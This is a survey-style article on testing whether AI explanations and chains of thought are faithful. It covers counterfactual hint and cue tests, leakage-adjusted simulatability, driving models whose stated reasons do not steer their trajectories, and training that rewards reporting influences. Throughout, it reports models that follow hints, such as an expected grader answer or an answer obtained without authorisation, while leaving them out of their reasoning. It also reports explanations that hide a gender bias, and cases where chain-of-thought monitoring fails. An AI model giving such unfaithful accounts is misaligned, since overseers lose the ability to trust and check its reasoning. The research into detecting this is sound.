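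When the explanation comes first, the label depends on it because the second network receives nothing else. The stated reason may still not be the real one, because the wording alone usually reveals the label. A network given human-written explanations recovered the label 96.83% of the time. The explaining network could therefore predict "contradiction" for a bad reason and then write an explanation worded like one for a contradiction. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, likewise note that such a network has to predict the label implicitly before it can explain it.

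They also found that explanations often don't contain enough information to determine the answer. On one set of common-sense questions, a model that received only the human-written explanation and the answer choices was right 68.63% of the time. Adding the question raised this to 80.84%. They therefore turned to models that produce the label and explanation together, and devised two tests of whether the outputs are connected.

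One test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the same mechanism produces the label and the explanation, both should fail at similar noise levels. On the common-sense questions, both stayed stable up to a noise variance of 15 and failed at 20.

The other test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the label and the explanation depend on the same input words. Wiegreffe and colleagues found the words that mattered most for the label using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input word would change the output. They then masked these words, up to 30% of the input, and retrained the model. This hurt the explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered for the explanation also made the labels worse. Both results held on e-SNLI and on two versions of the common-sense dataset.

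Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these properties as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and the tests seem fairly easy to pass. At a variance of 20, the model produced text such as "a hamburger is a hamburger", so two unconnected mechanisms in the same network would probably have failed together too. We would also expect any competent answer and any competent explanation to depend on the same words. If the question is why people eat a hamburger with friends, "friends" matters to both. Similarly, the frog's car would matter to both the policy and a person's rationale, even if they used it differently.

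### Language models that explain policies

Language models can now write explanations without a training set of human remarks about the task, which makes it easier to base the explanation on the particular agent. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent's recorded behaviour. The tree is a series of simple questions about the state that ends in an action. A language model then receives a description derived from the tree and explains the action. Agents with different policies produce different trees, so two frogs that make the same move could get different explanations.

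However, the explanation can be no more faithful than the tree. If the researchers record the cars' positions but not the game clock, the tree for the clock-driven frog will split on the cars' positions. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which uses language models to summarise an agent's whole policy from its behaviour, describes another problem with simplified models such as trees, which tend to match the policy less accurately the easier they are to read.

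*Translate Policy to Language* (2025) trains the language model itself to explain a policy's decisions. The prompt contains the preceding states, actions and rewards but not the decision, whereas the *Frogger* explainers received the move and so could always justify it. An explainer that has to work out the decision can get it wrong, which exposes at least some explanations that don't fit the policy. But the training reward also models people's differing opinions of an explanation, so the explainer is still trained partly to sound plausible.

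### Driving models that state their reasons

Vision-language-action models write their reasons before they act. A driving model, for example, receives camera images, writes about the scene and what to do, and then outputs a trajectory, the series of points the car should pass through. This text is a chain of thought, so it can help cause the action, unlike the *Frogger* captions.

The training text still consists largely of rationales for someone else's driving. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) extracts a car's actions from a recorded drive, then asks vision-language models for a reason that fits both the scene and the manoeuvre. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4.1 the scene and the human driver's future path and asks it to explain the path. In both papers, as with *Frogger*, the training target is what a sensible observer would say.

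Song and colleagues used about 50,000 such examples to train driving models with and without different kinds of information. The scores below are for driving over a three-second horizon in a simulation where other traffic does not react to the car. "Motion and route" means text about the car's speed, recent path and destination.

| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, written reasoning | 92.38 |
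| The same without reasoning | 92.60 |
| No images and no reasoning | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, but no motion or route | 79.19 |

Neither the reasoning nor the images improved the driving. Over three seconds a car mostly continues its current motion, so a model can score well by extrapolating. Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in the model's written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. In another test, they mirrored the car's recorded sideways motion. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but the written reasoning still supported the original one in every sample they inspected.

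A driving score can stay the same even if the trajectory changes, so it is better to measure the change itself. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, calls for evaluations of whether the reasoning is causally coupled to the driving. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran such a test on four models. They edited a model's text, let it produce a new trajectory, and calculated

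effect = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original)

where each distance is the average gap between two trajectories. Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase removes shifts that any rewording would cause. As a yardstick they used the change in trajectory when they blanked the cameras.

They also checked the unedited outputs by recording which side the trajectory ended on whenever a model's text specified left or right. The table combines the two measurements for three of the models. The text from the fourth, ORION, specified a direction too rarely to support a conclusion. One of the models comes from *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which trained it on a dataset of short causal explanations.

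| Model and test set | Trajectory went the stated way | Effect of rewriting the decision, relative to blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 8% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% |

AutoVLA's trajectory nearly always matched the decision stated in its text, but rewriting that decision had little effect on the trajectory. Deleting the text had a larger effect (19% and 26%), so the model seems to depend more on having some text there than on the particular decision stated. The text and trajectory probably match because both follow from something else, perhaps the driving instruction that AutoVLA also receives. Alpamayo-1.5's text had more influence on its trajectory, but the direction stated in the text predicted the actual direction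 no better than a coin toss.

The Alpamayo figures need some care, because these models' explanations often describe only a slight nudge around an obstacle, which a bend in the road could outweigh. Even so, "left" and "right" trajectories should generally end in different places. Their median endpoints were 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo-1.5, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

The stated reasons did at least respond to the scene. When Manalu and colleagues edited the images to erase the object a model had cited, the model's new explanation never cited that object as present, but its new trajectory sometimes contradicted the new explanation.

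Researchers can also train a model so that its text and actions agree. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) divided a driving model's reasoning into a scene description, a justification and a decision such as "yield". They trained a critic to check five links between the scene, these three parts and the trajectory, and rewarded the driving model when the links held. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, the justification fitted the trajectory 71.1% of the time after this training, compared with 59.1% after training for accurate trajectories alone and 43.2% before either kind of training. All five links held in 61.4%, 43.4% and 27.7% of cases, respectively. Training for consistency slightly reduced accuracy, with an average trajectory error of 4.32 instead of 4.17.

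Gemini 3.1 Pro both labeled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning that judge's preferences. Foutter and colleagues also state that a model could pass all five checks and still compute its trajectory without using the text. Such a model would show a high match and a weak effect, as AutoVLA does.

They hoped that consistent reasoning would help most in rare emergencies, so they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In this small set, their model recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for the best of the other models.

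## Tests that change the input

Suppose a language model plays *Frogger* from a written description of the board and gives a reason for each move. In a counterfactual test, researchers run the model once, then add the sentence "The last player went left here" to the prompt and run it again. If the frog now goes left instead of forward, the added sentence probably caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt was different. A faithful explanation of the new move should mention the last player.

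This design tests the what-if claim in an explanation without anyone having to judge what a good reason would be. The table shows invented results for 200 boards.

| | Reason mentions the last player | Reason does not |
|---|---|---|
| Move changed to left (40 boards) | 30 | 10 |
| Move did not change (160 boards) | 16 | 144 |

A naive test uses only the top row. The reason mentions the last player in 30 of the 40 cases where the sentence mattered, so the model scores 75%. A model that copied its whole prompt into every explanation would mention the last player on all 200 boards and score 100%, but a reader would learn nothing about which parts of the prompt mattered.

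The bottom row exposes the problem. The first model mentions the sentence on only 10% of the boards where it made no difference, while the copying model mentions it on all of them. The phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no quantities, takes all four cells into account:

φ = (30 · 144 − 10 · 16) / √(40 · 160 · 46 · 154) ≈ 0.62

For the copying model, mentions never vary, so they can't correlate with anything, and researchers score it as 0.

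### Cues, inserted words and damaged reasoning

Most later tests derive from three papers published in 2023. Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

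Atanasova and colleagues made smaller edits. They inserted text into the input, and if the answer changed, they checked whether the new explanation contained the insertion. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has to decide whether a sentence about people in a carriage "pulled by four horses" implies or contradicts the statement that the horses are scrawny. Its original explanation was that the horses could be scrawny or not. After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", its explanation was that the horses are joyous and therefore not scrawny, which passes the test.

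Lanham and colleagues left the question alone and damaged the chain of thought in four ways:

- They cut it off early and asked for an answer.
- They put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
- They paraphrased the first part and let the model write the rest.
- They replaced the whole text with meaningless filler, such as dots.

If the answer depends on the written reasoning, then cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with filler should change the answer, but paraphrasing it should not. Later versions of these tests, including the one in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.3 scores 0.6. Lanham and colleagues found that how much Claude models' answers depended on the written reasoning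 varied substantially from task to task.

Damaging the written reasoning tests whether the answer depends on it, which Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness. Planting a cue tests whether the explanation matches the factors behind the decision, which they call explanatory faithfulness. Suppose a cue steers a model's written reasoning towards "left", and the answer follows from that reasoning, but the text never mentions the cue. The model passes Lanham's tests but fails Turpin's. A model that settles on "left" before it writes anything and then correctly names the cue would fail Lanham's tests but pass Turpin's.

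*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies a similar idea to explanations in general. The model edits its own explanation to support a different answer, then answers the question again with the edited explanation in the prompt. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. This seems a weak test, because a model that follows any text in its prompt would pass regardless of its original explanation.

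### Weighing the effect against the mention

Siegel and colleagues pointed out that copying the entire input passes the word-insertion test. They also objected to counting only changed answers. A word that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% may flip the answer and count as relevant, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% counts as irrelevant. They therefore measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's answer probabilities before and after it, P and Q:

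TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

The sum runs over the possible answers. For "joyous" the distance was 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), is the correlation across many insertions between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word:

CCT = corr(TVD, mention)

Suppose four inserted words have distances of 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. If the explanations mention only the words with distances of 0.7 and 0.5, the correlation is 0.96. If they mention only those with 0.7 and 0.1, it is 0.26.

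The two tests can disagree sharply. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and then explained:

| Task | Explanation omitted a word that changed the answer | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Spotting the sentence that defies common sense (ComVE) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA did best on the first measure and worst on the second, because its explanations are long and repeat much of the question. On e-SNLI, the largest model scored well above the smallest (0.245). Writing the explanation before the answer gave no consistent advantage.

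The test only searches for the inserted word, so it passes explanations that use the word illogically and fails those that use a synonym instead. A follow-up paper, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025), simplifies the measure by recording only whether the answer changed, which reduces it to the phi coefficient from the *Frogger* example. The paper proves that a strategy with no information about which words matter has an expected score of at most 0.

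In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change concepts instead of single words. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, each with a few good qualities. It chose the woman 74% of the time. With the genders swapped and nothing else changed, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender.

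For a question x and a concept C, the causal effect (CE) is the average KL divergence between the answers to an edited question x′ and the answers to the original. The average runs over the alternative values of the concept:

CE = average over x′ of Σ P(answer | x′) · log [ P(answer | x′) / P(answer | x) ]

In the nursing example there is one edited question, so the effect of gender is 0.70 · log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42 with natural logarithms. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations, over the original and edited questions, that present the concept as a cause. For gender it is 0. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between the two across all its concepts:

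faithfulness = corr(CE, EE)

Suppose age and skills have causal effects of 0.05 and 0.10, and the explanations mention them 67% and 84% of the time. With gender included, the score is about −0.95, because gender has the largest effect and is the only concept the explanations leave out.

Matton and colleagues use a second language model to list the concepts, rewrite the questions and identify which concepts an explanation presents as causes. Because estimates from a few answers per question would be noisy, they fit one statistical model to the whole dataset, assuming that related concepts have effects of similar size. On questions about social bias, they found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet omitted the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers.

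This method is more useful than a single score to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because it identifies what the explanations leave out. An employer who learns that they omit gender can stop using the model to compare men with women. The correlation deserves more caution because it ignores scale. A model that cites every concept between 90% and 100% of the time could have a correlation of 1 if the small differences followed the causal effects.

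### How often reasoning models mention a hint

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, can still leave out what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two of them multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to an answer. By Young's account, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so length isn't evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced it.

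Young repeated the test on 12 models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then with each of six hints that all pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the reasoning in 10,276 such cases and found that 69.7% acknowledged the hint. The models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and their size explained very little of the difference. The type of hint mattered a good deal:

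| Hint | Influenced cases | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Question metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

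The choice of judge alone can change the measured rate substantially. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same cases and got overall rates of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 97.3% with a classifier that first searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to language models. The order of the hints in the table therefore depends partly on the judge, and a higher rate in a newer paper doesn't show that models have improved.

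Testers must also choose which text counts as the explanation. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, of 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer, 55.4% contained an acknowledgment of it only in the reasoning and 11.8% contained none. A user who sees only the final answer would miss most of these influences.

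A model might also switch to the hinted answer by chance, in which case there is no influence to report. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then hinting at a wrong answer that the model is unlikely to guess on its own.

Agents also read emails, documents and tool output, where a cue can be less obvious. In August 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues) tested whether a cue's form and location affect faithfulness in 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. All 15 have downloadable weights, so the results don't cover the leading closed models. In one scenario, the model advises on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue reveals the user's politics. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material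 such as emails, and it appears in either the user's message or a tool result.

Gema and colleagues looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer, which is stricter than a mention of the user's views. They then calculated the share of all answers that followed the cue without such a statement:

unstated adoption = share that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the decision, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

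Every model stated its decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The rate of adopting a cue without stating it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven of them and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because the rate rose for cues in the user's message.

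Across the four conditions, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the cue. Each issue has only two sides, so some answers would have matched the user's side even without the cue. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position when the cue was absent. The comparison between user messages and tool results is stronger evidence than the individual rates, because the cue was worded identically in both.

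### When answers vary from run to run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A single pair of runs can't show that a cue caused a change, but many runs can show the smallest share of answers it must have influenced. In October 2026, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, used this approach on medical diagnosis. Let p₁ be the rate of correct diagnoses when the patient's record includes some fact, and p₀ the rate when it does not. Then

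R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the minimum share of correct diagnoses that the fact influenced, or 0 if p₁ is below p₀. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it. At most 40 of every 100 runs could have reached the right diagnosis without using the patient's sex, so at least 10 of the 50 correct diagnoses used it, and R is 20%. The calculation assumes that adding a fact doesn't make the model better at reaching the diagnosis by other routes.

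The score is the share of correct diagnoses whose reasoning uses the fact, divided by R and capped at 1. If R is 0.20 and the reasoning uses the patient's sex in 5% of correct diagnoses, the score is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. A judge model separated facts that the reasoning used from facts it only restated.

Emmons and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation for why chains of thought leave out hints. On easy questions, a model can settle on an answer before it reasons, and the chain of thought may only justify that answer afterwards. They argued that when a question requires written reasoning, the text should reveal what influenced the answer. To test this, Bürger and colleagues selected diagnoses that the model would give with a probability below 1% if it had to answer immediately.

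For Qwen3-8B on thyroid disease, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses and a note reading "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning still almost never used either. When the researchers added each fact after the model had finished the reasoning it needed, sex had only 7% of its full effect and the note had 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning without appearing in it.

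The researchers tested models of up to 31 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently. They also acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by describing every fact as influential. The bottom row of the two-by-two table is missing again. This is hard to avoid, because a fact that doesn't change how often the model gets the diagnosis right may still have affected its wrong answers. The researchers therefore can't be sure that a mention of such a fact is false.

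### Consistency or faithfulness?

According to Siegel and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) raised a more basic objection, that many tests of faithfulness actually measure self-consistency. The researcher compares two outputs, the answer and the explanation, without examining the computation that produced them. Different computations can produce the same behaviour, as with the clock-driven frog.

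The objection holds for claims about content but is weaker for what-if claims. If adding "The last player went left here" reliably makes the frog go left, the sentence is a cause of the move, whatever happens inside the network, and an explanation that denies this is wrong. Input tests can therefore catch false explanations, but only for the inputs that testers change.

Parcalabescu and Frank proposed CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and scores the similarity of the two patterns from −1 to 1. This avoids editing the question by hand, but it shares the main weakness of Wiegreffe and colleagues' word-importance test, which is that the same words can matter to the answer and the explanation for different reasons. Tutek and colleagues (2025) change the model instead, making it unlearn one step of its reasoning and checking whether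 its answer changes.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defend chains of thought against the hint tests. They argue that an explanation that omits the hint may only be incomplete, as every explanation is to some degree. Their evidence comes mainly from three small models, where hint tests rated at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. Many of those rated unfaithful passed other tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of those the researchers could check passed the unlearning test.

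They also found that the hint often appears if the model gets more attempts. From n chains of thought that lead to the hinted answer, of which c mention the hint, they estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, gemma-3-4b reached almost 0.9 after 16 attempts. The two other models stayed below 0.5, and for less conversational hints, such as metadata, extra attempts barely helped.

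This result is possible even if most explanations don't mention the hint. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning it, a chance of about 13% would be enough to give a 0.9 probability of at least one mention in 16 attempts. Someone who reads a single explanation would then miss the hint about 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it, which agrees with the thyroid experiment. They take this as a sign that the text is part of the real process, while Bürger and colleagues count the omission as a failure. Both readings fit the evidence, and which one to use depends on what the reader needs. An incomplete explanation may be enough for a doctor who wants to follow the main steps of a diagnosis, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether the patient's sex affected it.

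### Whether the measures agree

If these measures all captured the same property, they should at least agree on clear cases. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) checked this with pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and counted how often each measure scored the faithful one higher. Every measure it tested often did no better than chance, or only slightly better.

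*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* examined how training a model to score higher on one faithfulness measure affects its scores on others. The researchers had three small models write several chains of thought per question, scored them with one measure, and trained the models towards the highest-scoring ones. Training on one of Lanham's four tests improved the score on another of the four in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If the tests were interchangeable, scores should have improved in nearly every comparison.

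Training on the unlearning test more reliably improved results on the other kinds of measure, doing so in 24 of 30 comparisons on the first dataset and 23 of 25 on the second. The researchers left out hint tests because the results depend so much on how the judge identifies an acknowledgement.

Some individual results are still useful despite the disagreement. The swapped applications clearly show that GPT-3.5 preferred female nurses, and its explanations clearly leave out gender. However, a general statement such as "this model's explanations are 70% faithful" means little unless it specifies the test, the judge and the kind of cue.

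### Training models to mention what influenced them

Ordinary training can widen the gap between behaviour and explanation. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for good outputs, so if a hint helps it get the right answer, the reward favours using the hint whether or not the reasoning mentions it. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when RL increased a model's use of hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar pattern in arithmetic problems with hints, where the model followed wrong hints more often as training went on but still rarely mentioned them. Four modified training methods substantially raised the rate of mentions and made the answer depend more on the written reasoning.

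In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues turned the two-by-two table itself into a training signal. One of their questions asks why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the edited version has Jordan "secretly" staying late. Training works as follows:

1. The model answers both versions. Influence I is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they don't.
2. In a fresh context, the model receives the edited question with its own answer and writes 16 explanations.
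3. For each explanation, mention M is 1 if it contains a form of the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.
5. The training algorithm makes explanations that earned more than the others in their group more likely.

The insertion changes the answer in exactly half of the training examples, so a model that always mentions the inserted word, or never mentions it, gets an average reward of 0.5 and a phi coefficient of 0.

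Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with either random words, such as "secretly", or opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. With random words, the phi coefficient between whether the explanation mentioned the word and whether the word influenced the model rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If the explanations mention the word half the time, 0.536 means that mention and influence match in about 77% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

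They also trained versions of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. These models learned to predict the influence of random words about as well (0.537 and 0.552), but their explanations still didn't mention it. Evidently, a model that can detect an influence won't necessarily report it.

The RL gains carried over to two datasets the models had not trained on, with a best score of 0.691. They carried over much less well to a different kind of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, but training on opinions didn't help it with random words. Qwen showed no similar transfer in either direction. So a developer who trains a model to report a teacher's opinion can't assume it will also report a stray detail in an email.

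The results for opinions need checking. The paper reports the same scores for the yes-or-no training and the RL training, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, although the scores measure different abilities. Its best score on new datasets, 0.691, is also the same for both. One set may be a copying error, so the figures for random words are safer to rely on.

A deeper problem is that Cheah and colleagues labelled the influential insertions only once, before training, and did not update the labels as the model changed. By the end of training, an insertion labelled "influential" might no longer have changed the answer. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels, which would raise the score without making the explanations more accurate about what drives those decisions. They propose recalculating the labels at every training step.

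## Tests of whether explanations help predict behaviour

A counterfactual test checks an explanation against one change that the researchers chose. People who read explanations usually want something broader, which is to know what the agent will do next time. Tests of simulatability measure this. A reader predicts the agent's behaviour on a set of cases, with and without the explanation, and the score is the difference:

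gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a language model plays *Frogger*, and a reader has to predict its moves on 100 new boards. She gets 70 right after studying some of its earlier moves, and 82 right after also reading its explanations of those moves. The explanations improved her score by 12 points out of a possible 30, or 40% of the possible improvement. Without the first measurement, an evaluator would credit the explanations with all 82 correct predictions, although the reader could make most of them by assuming that the frog avoids cars.

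Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two versions of the task. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of that input. Counterfactual simulation tests an explanation's claim about what would happen if the input changed, but the reader has to work out what the explanation implies about the particular edit.

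### When the explanation gives away the answer

The caption "I moved left to avoid the car" contains the word "left". If the test asks for the frog's move on that same board, every reader will get it right without learning anything about the policy. This problem is called leakage, and Hase and Bansal designed their study to avoid it and some related problems:

- They tested readers on different inputs from the ones they had explained.
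- They first measured how well readers did after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- They balanced the cases in which the model was right and wrong, so readers couldn't succeed by giving the correct answer.
- They required a prediction for every case, so an explanation that covered only a few cases had no advantage.

Thirty-two undergraduates made over 2,100 predictions about two neural networks, one that judged film reviews and one that guessed people's incomes. The explanations were mostly word weights, rules and similar cases, not sentences. Only two of 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, and about one would be expected to do so by chance. The larger improvement, 11.25 points on the income data, came from LIME, a method that approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum of features. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict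 how much the explanations helped them.

It is harder to separate explained cases from test cases when each explanation is a sentence about one particular case. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human-written explanations reveal the answer about 85% of the time for common-sense questions and 97% of the time for the sentence pairs in e-SNLI. They therefore kept the explained cases in the test and adjusted the score. An explanation counts as leaking if the reader can name the model's output from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) gives the two groups equal weight, however many cases each contains:

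LAS = ½ (gain where the explanation leaks + gain where it does not)

Here is an invented example with 100 boards:

| | Boards | Right from the board alone | Right from board and caption | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption alone reveals the move | 80 | 56 | 80 | 30 points |
| Caption alone does not reveal it | 20 | 12 | 10 | −10 points |

The reader goes from 68 correct predictions to 90, an unadjusted gain of 22 points. The adjusted score is only 10 points because the captions that didn't leak made her predictions worse.

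Hase and colleagues used a small language model as the reader and compared several ways to produce explanations. These are some of their results for common-sense questions:

| Source of the explanation | Reader's accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.11% | 14.73 |
| One model answers, then explains with its answer in view | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| One model explains without its answer in view | 81.05% | −7.07 |
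| A model writes an explanation for every possible answer, and a second model chooses | 88.53% | 10.32 |

The model that explained with its answer in view gave the reader the highest accuracy, even higher than people's explanations did, but its adjusted score was indistinguishable from zero. Online workers' ratings had the same weakness as raw accuracy, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

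The formula only partly corrects for captions that give away the answer. In the *Frogger* example, all of the positive gain still comes from boards where the caption reveals the move. The formula limits how much those boards count, but it can't separate the effect of revealing the move from the effect of whatever else the caption conveys. Testing readers on other inputs, as the 2020 student study did, avoids this problem more completely.

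### Expectations about related questions

Suppose a language model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built a test on such expectations. A language model writes related questions, and human readers say what answer the explanation implies for each, or that it implies none. The main score is

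precision = matching answers / questions for which the reader could infer an answer

Suppose readers can use an explanation to infer the model's answers to six of ten related questions. If the model gives the inferred answer to five of those six, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. A second score, generality, measures how varied the six questions are. An explanation about all birds should apply to more varied questions than one about eagles.

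Precision does not depend on whether the explanation is true. "All birds can fly" is false, but it is precise if the model also answers that penguins can fly. A true explanation can also be imprecise. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, it said yes and correctly explained that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but it said no when they asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. Across their tests, precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make its explanations more precise.

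Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions with two possible answers. Reasoning written before the answer did not do substantially better than an explanation written afterwards. When the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect a very bad explanation.

The 80% is hard to interpret, though, because there is no measurement of how well readers predict the answers without the explanation. Readers who know some geography can often guess GPT-4's answers. Readers also had to fill gaps in the explanation with their own knowledge. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks but doesn't classify pigs as omnivores, it can consistently answer that pigs can't use chopsticks and still lose points.

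### Self-explanations as predictors

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the missing baseline. The researchers asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make and explain two-way decisions about medical patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. A panel of five language models, some of them among the 18, then predicted each model's decision in a similar case. To keep the similar cases realistic, the researchers took most of them from the original datasets and allowed at most two features to differ.

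The explanations helped predict every model's behaviour. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. They helped most on diabetes (42.8% on average) and least on moral dilemmas (6.0%).

Some explanations made predictions worse than having no explanation. For the models listed in the paper, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

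Positive gains don't prove that the explanations describe what the model did, because any sensible reason for a decision might help a reader predict similar decisions. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had made the same decision. The figures are shares of the possible improvement:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
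|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

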